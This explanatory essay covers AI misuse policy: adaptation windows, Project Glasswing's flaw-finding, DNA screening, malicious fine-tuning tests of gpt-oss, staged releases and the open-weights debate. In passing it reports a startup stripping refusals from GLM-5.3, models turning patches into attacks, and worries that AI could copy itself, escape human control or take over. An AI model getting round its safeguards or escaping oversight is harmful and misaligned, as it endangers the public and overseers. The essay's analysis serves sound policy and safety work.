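Unlike a game, a dangerous AI ability is still valuable after a few months. Delaying its spread prevents the attacks that would have happened in the meantime, but any lasting benefit depends on how people use that time.

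### The adaptation window

The adaptation window is the time between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it becomes widely available. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls it an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, her reply to a proposal to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models.

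Toner objects that an ability gets cheaper to reproduce once somebody has achieved it. Governments can monitor the most advanced models because training one takes enormous computing power. But a terrorist who wants to hack a power grid needs only a model that is good enough. Toner imagines a world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

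Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that falling costs also let the biggest spenders train better models, so those spenders will probably be the first to discover each dangerous ability. They can then warn others and use their stronger models for defense while the ability is still rare.

Whether the window is long enough depends on how long the defense takes. If defenders start s months after the ability appears and need D months, and the window lasts W months, the number of months in which attackers have the ability and defenders aren't ready is

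s + D − W

or zero if that is negative. Suppose the window is five months and defenders start after one. A defense that takes six months leaves a gap of two months, and delaying the ability's spread by two more months would close it completely. A defense that takes three years leaves a gap of 32 months, and the same delay only cuts it to 30.

Starting work on defenses two months earlier helps as much as delaying the spread by two months. That is why Toner emphasizes forecasting, and why she thought it was already time to start work on defenses against novices using AI to make known pathogens. She doesn't promise that this will be enough, and she is pessimistic about our chances if several dangerous abilities arrive within a few years.

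*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts protective measures by when they act. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. The company can keep staff contact details private to make the attempt harder (avoidance), train staff to recognize such emails so that fewer attempts succeed (defense), and plant false documents on its servers so that a successful thief gains less (remedy).

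### A head start for software

Project Glasswing was an attempt to use this time for cybersecurity. It gave roughly 50 organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic reported that they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as an older Claude model had helped it find two versions earlier. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants.

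These organizations mostly have staff who can fix what the model finds. Open-source software often depends on volunteers, and fixing it has been much harder. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself. By May, it had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, and 75 had been fixed. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

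By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all kinds in 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629 of the flaws, or about 12%. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts 217 fixes for 37,966 findings, or 0.6%.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains most of the difference. The 217 are flaws that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every fix that maintainers have published, whether or not they answered the report. Anthropic also hadn't yet told maintainers about most of the 37,966 findings, so nobody could have been expected to fix them. The 12% is therefore the fairer number. It leaves out whatever companies such as Microsoft and Cisco have quietly repaired in their own products, which outsiders can't count. (VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and its article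 ends with an advertisement for them.)

VulnCheck is still right that finding flaws has far outpaced fixing them. Between September 8 and November 2, the ledger gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes. Many of the findings also waste maintainers' time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, rated six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine. Anthropic says 94.2% of the findings that outside firms have checked are real, but those firms have checked only about 17% of the total.

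VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. It takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, which may be right, but a successful head start would produce the same result, because the purpose was to fix flaws before attackers used them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking for trust while refusing to release details. Withholding details of unpatched flaws is normal and sensible, but it means outsiders have been unable to verify many of the claims about Glasswing.

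A fix protects people only once they install it, so researchers conventionally wait about 45 days after a patch before they describe the flaw in public. This convention assumes attackers can't learn much from the patch itself, but the open-weight model GLM-5.3 has done so with Firefox. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports a similar argument by Anil Madhavapeddy, that open-source projects should patch and release much faster because AI agents can turn small public clues into working attacks.

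More careful checking would help with the backlog. Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Money should help too. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security.

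The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months in cybersecurity, and Glasswing had been running for seven months at the November count. So the lag was long enough for a company like Mozilla to use well, but too short for volunteers to work through thousands of reports.

### Biology takes longer

Copying a software patch costs almost nothing, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and given to each person. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in July 2026 that capable models might let people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials. He wrote that defending against such a virus would take years even in the best case, and pointed to Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine program. Pilz and colleagues had also warned that biotechnology may favor attackers so heavily that defenders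 need more than a better model.

Some preparations don't require knowing which pathogen is coming. Toner suggests stockpiles of protective equipment, better monitoring for outbreaks, drugs that work against many viruses, and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. She says she isn't a biosecurity expert and offers these only as a sketch. A government could buy masks within months, but a universal flu vaccine is a research project with no certain end date, so a few extra months before open-weight models catch up would make little difference to it.

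DNA synthesis screening might be quick enough to set up in the time a limit buys. Many laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies instead of making their own. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. A would-be terrorist with instructions from an AI model would still need to get the DNA.

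Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, thinks much better screening software and strict identity checks could remove most of the risk from amateurs who use AI to make bioweapons. He doesn't expect this to last once AI can help design new weapons, presumably because a new sequence might not resemble anything on a screening list. Screening also depends on the least careful supplier, since a customer rejected by one company can try another.

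Progress on rules for screening DNA orders has been poor. President Biden's 2023 order on AI sought to make laboratories that receive federal research funding buy from suppliers that screen. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and in May 2025 he told officials to revise or replace the screening rules written under it. Greenblatt wrote that year that the necessary biological defenses weren't in place. In late 2026, Tse and colleagues listed mandatory checks by DNA suppliers among the measures that would let a society withstand more AI risk.

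Unlike safeguards inside a model, screening and patching work whichever model the attacker uses. Once Mozilla has repaired a flaw and users have installed the update, that flaw is useless to an attacker with a hosted model, an altered open-weight model, stolen weights or no AI at all. Similarly, when a DNA company refuses a dangerous order, the refusal blocks that order whatever model the buyer used. Fine-tuning can't undo either defense, since neither is in the weights. These defenses can still fall behind as AI improves, because a stronger model may find a flaw that earlier ones missed.

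### The last decision a developer controls

Nobody can recall published weights, so the decision to release them is a developer's last chance to prevent misuse by everyone who would download the model. Before releasing the weights, the developer has to judge what those people could turn the model into.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers tested how dangerous a well-equipped attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* calls their method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them by trial and error, with access to a web browser. For hacking, they had it practice on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text.

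They then compared the altered gpt-oss with other models. It did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both subjects, and was at most slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

The comparison with o3 offers little reassurance unless o3 itself was safe. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that a well-tuned o3 could substantially help amateurs with such weapons, noting that o3 had beaten expert virologists on a test of laboratory problems.

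The test also goes out of date. It showed what one team could get out of gpt-oss with the methods of mid-2025. Anyone who has the weights can now try newer training methods, better software for running AI agents, or training examples written by much stronger models, so people can probably do more with the same weights. But gpt-oss now adds less to what an attacker can already get from other open-weight models, since much stronger ones are available.

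Comparing each new release with the last can also hide a large total increase in danger. If every release is only 5% more dangerous than the best model already available, each looks acceptable, but ten in a row would raise the danger by 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). So Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever the training data, training methods, the model's tools or the form of release changes significantly.

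### Release in stages

A framework that the safety organization Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai in 2026 sorts models into zones by risk. A developer can publish a green-zone model in full if even a maliciously fine-tuned version would be acceptable. A yellow-zone model gets a restricted or staged release, for example to vetted researchers only. The developer suspends the release of a red-zone model.

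The developer chooses the zone by comparing the model's risks with society's capacity to cope. Those risks depend on the model's dangerous abilities, who might misuse it and the settings in which they might run it. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to release today but acceptable in a few years, if defenses improve faster than attackers do. Tse and colleagues think the threshold should be lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because one release reaches everyone from casual users to well-funded teams.

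This is a sensible way to think about the decision, but it leaves the developer a lot of freedom. Developers make an overall judgment instead of applying a separate test for each factor, and the framework allows for them to reach different conclusions about the same model. It is also unclear whose capacity to cope should count, because the weights will reach countries with far weaker defenses than the developer's own.

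Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a staged release. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through Z.ai's servers, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Each stage gives defenders some time and the developer a chance to stop. Z.ai issued its release statement on August 14, 2026, but by August 31 the startup Abliteration was offering a version without the original refusals. The stages delayed public access to the weights but did not limit what people could do with them afterward.

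### Should developers release the weights at all?

In July 2026, after reports that American officials might ban companies from using Chinese open-weight models, many technology companies signed an open letter in support of open weights. Amodei replied in Anthropic's statement that the company had never called for such a ban. He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access to AI, increase competition and give customers more control. He also pointed out that a ban on American businesses wouldn't stop terrorists, who are unlikely to operate as legitimate American businesses.

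He disagreed with two claims he attributed to the letter: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and biology was his main example. He proposed instead mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. (An alignment risk is the risk that the model itself pursues goals its developers didn't intend.) Smaller models from startups and universities would be exempt.

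The letter's case is strongest in cybersecurity. Defenders can run an open-weight model on their own machines and adapt it to their own systems, as Hugging Face did when hosted models refused to help it investigate a break-in. They can also fix the flaws they find. But the word "necessarily" is still too strong, because the maintainers of small projects may learn of more flaws than they can repair, while attackers need only one. In biology, Amodei has the better argument, since wider access to a model does very little to speed up vaccine manufacturing.

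Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and many companies save money by using open ones. Mandatory testing would be fairer than a ban on models from one country, but it would have to be global to work, as Amodei concedes. He thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because they would endanger China too. Somebody would also have to decide what result counts as failing, and the test would become outdated, as OpenAI's has.

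Greenblatt estimated that releasing open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make bioweapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. This is an average over many possible futures, most in which nothing happens and a few in which millions die. He took COVID-19's death toll as about 30 million and thought such models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points.

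An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 0.001 × 30 million = 30,000 deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.33 points, or some of the pandemics would have to be much deadlier than COVID-19. Greenblatt says the worst cases account for much of the risk. He also assumes that hosted models have good safeguards, so that open weights make a real difference, and that at least a few slightly competent people want to start a pandemic. He calls the estimate very uncertain. One reader objected that terrorists rarely seem to look for the most destructive methods available.

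Greenblatt doesn't think that people worried about AI should campaign against releasing such models. He worries more that much more powerful AI will escape human control, and he thinks open weights reduce that risk by helping outside safety researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. He put the expected deaths from AI takeover and other sources at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. On those figures, open release would only have to reduce these expected deaths by one part in 16,000 to save as many lives as it would take in a year.

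This argument relies on an effect that is too small to measure and may not even be positive. Open weights also help people outside the big companies make AI more powerful, which Greenblatt thinks is probably bad. Another reader replied that safety researchers had hardly used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with small ones. If so, developers could provide most of the research benefit by releasing small models and keeping the largest ones closed. Greenblatt accepted that large open-weight models might not matter much for safety research, though he expected researchers to use bigger models over time. He also said the case for open weights would be much weaker if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

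Even in 2025, he expected open release to become harmful once models could speed up AI research substantially, perhaps by half, or copy themselves and survive without human help. Tse and colleagues leave the loss of human control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. That is a serious omission in a framework for the most capable open-weight models, since a developer can't shut down a dangerous model that is running on other people's computers.

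Greenblatt and Amodei disagree less about what to do than their arguments suggest. Both want serious testing before release, and Greenblatt also wants developers of open-weight models to filter out virology data and lobby for better DNA screening. He guesses that removing the data could cut the risk by a factor of two or three. He estimates 100,000 expected deaths a year, so even halving the risk would prevent 50,000 expected deaths a year. That makes filtering well worth doing, whatever one thinks of open release.
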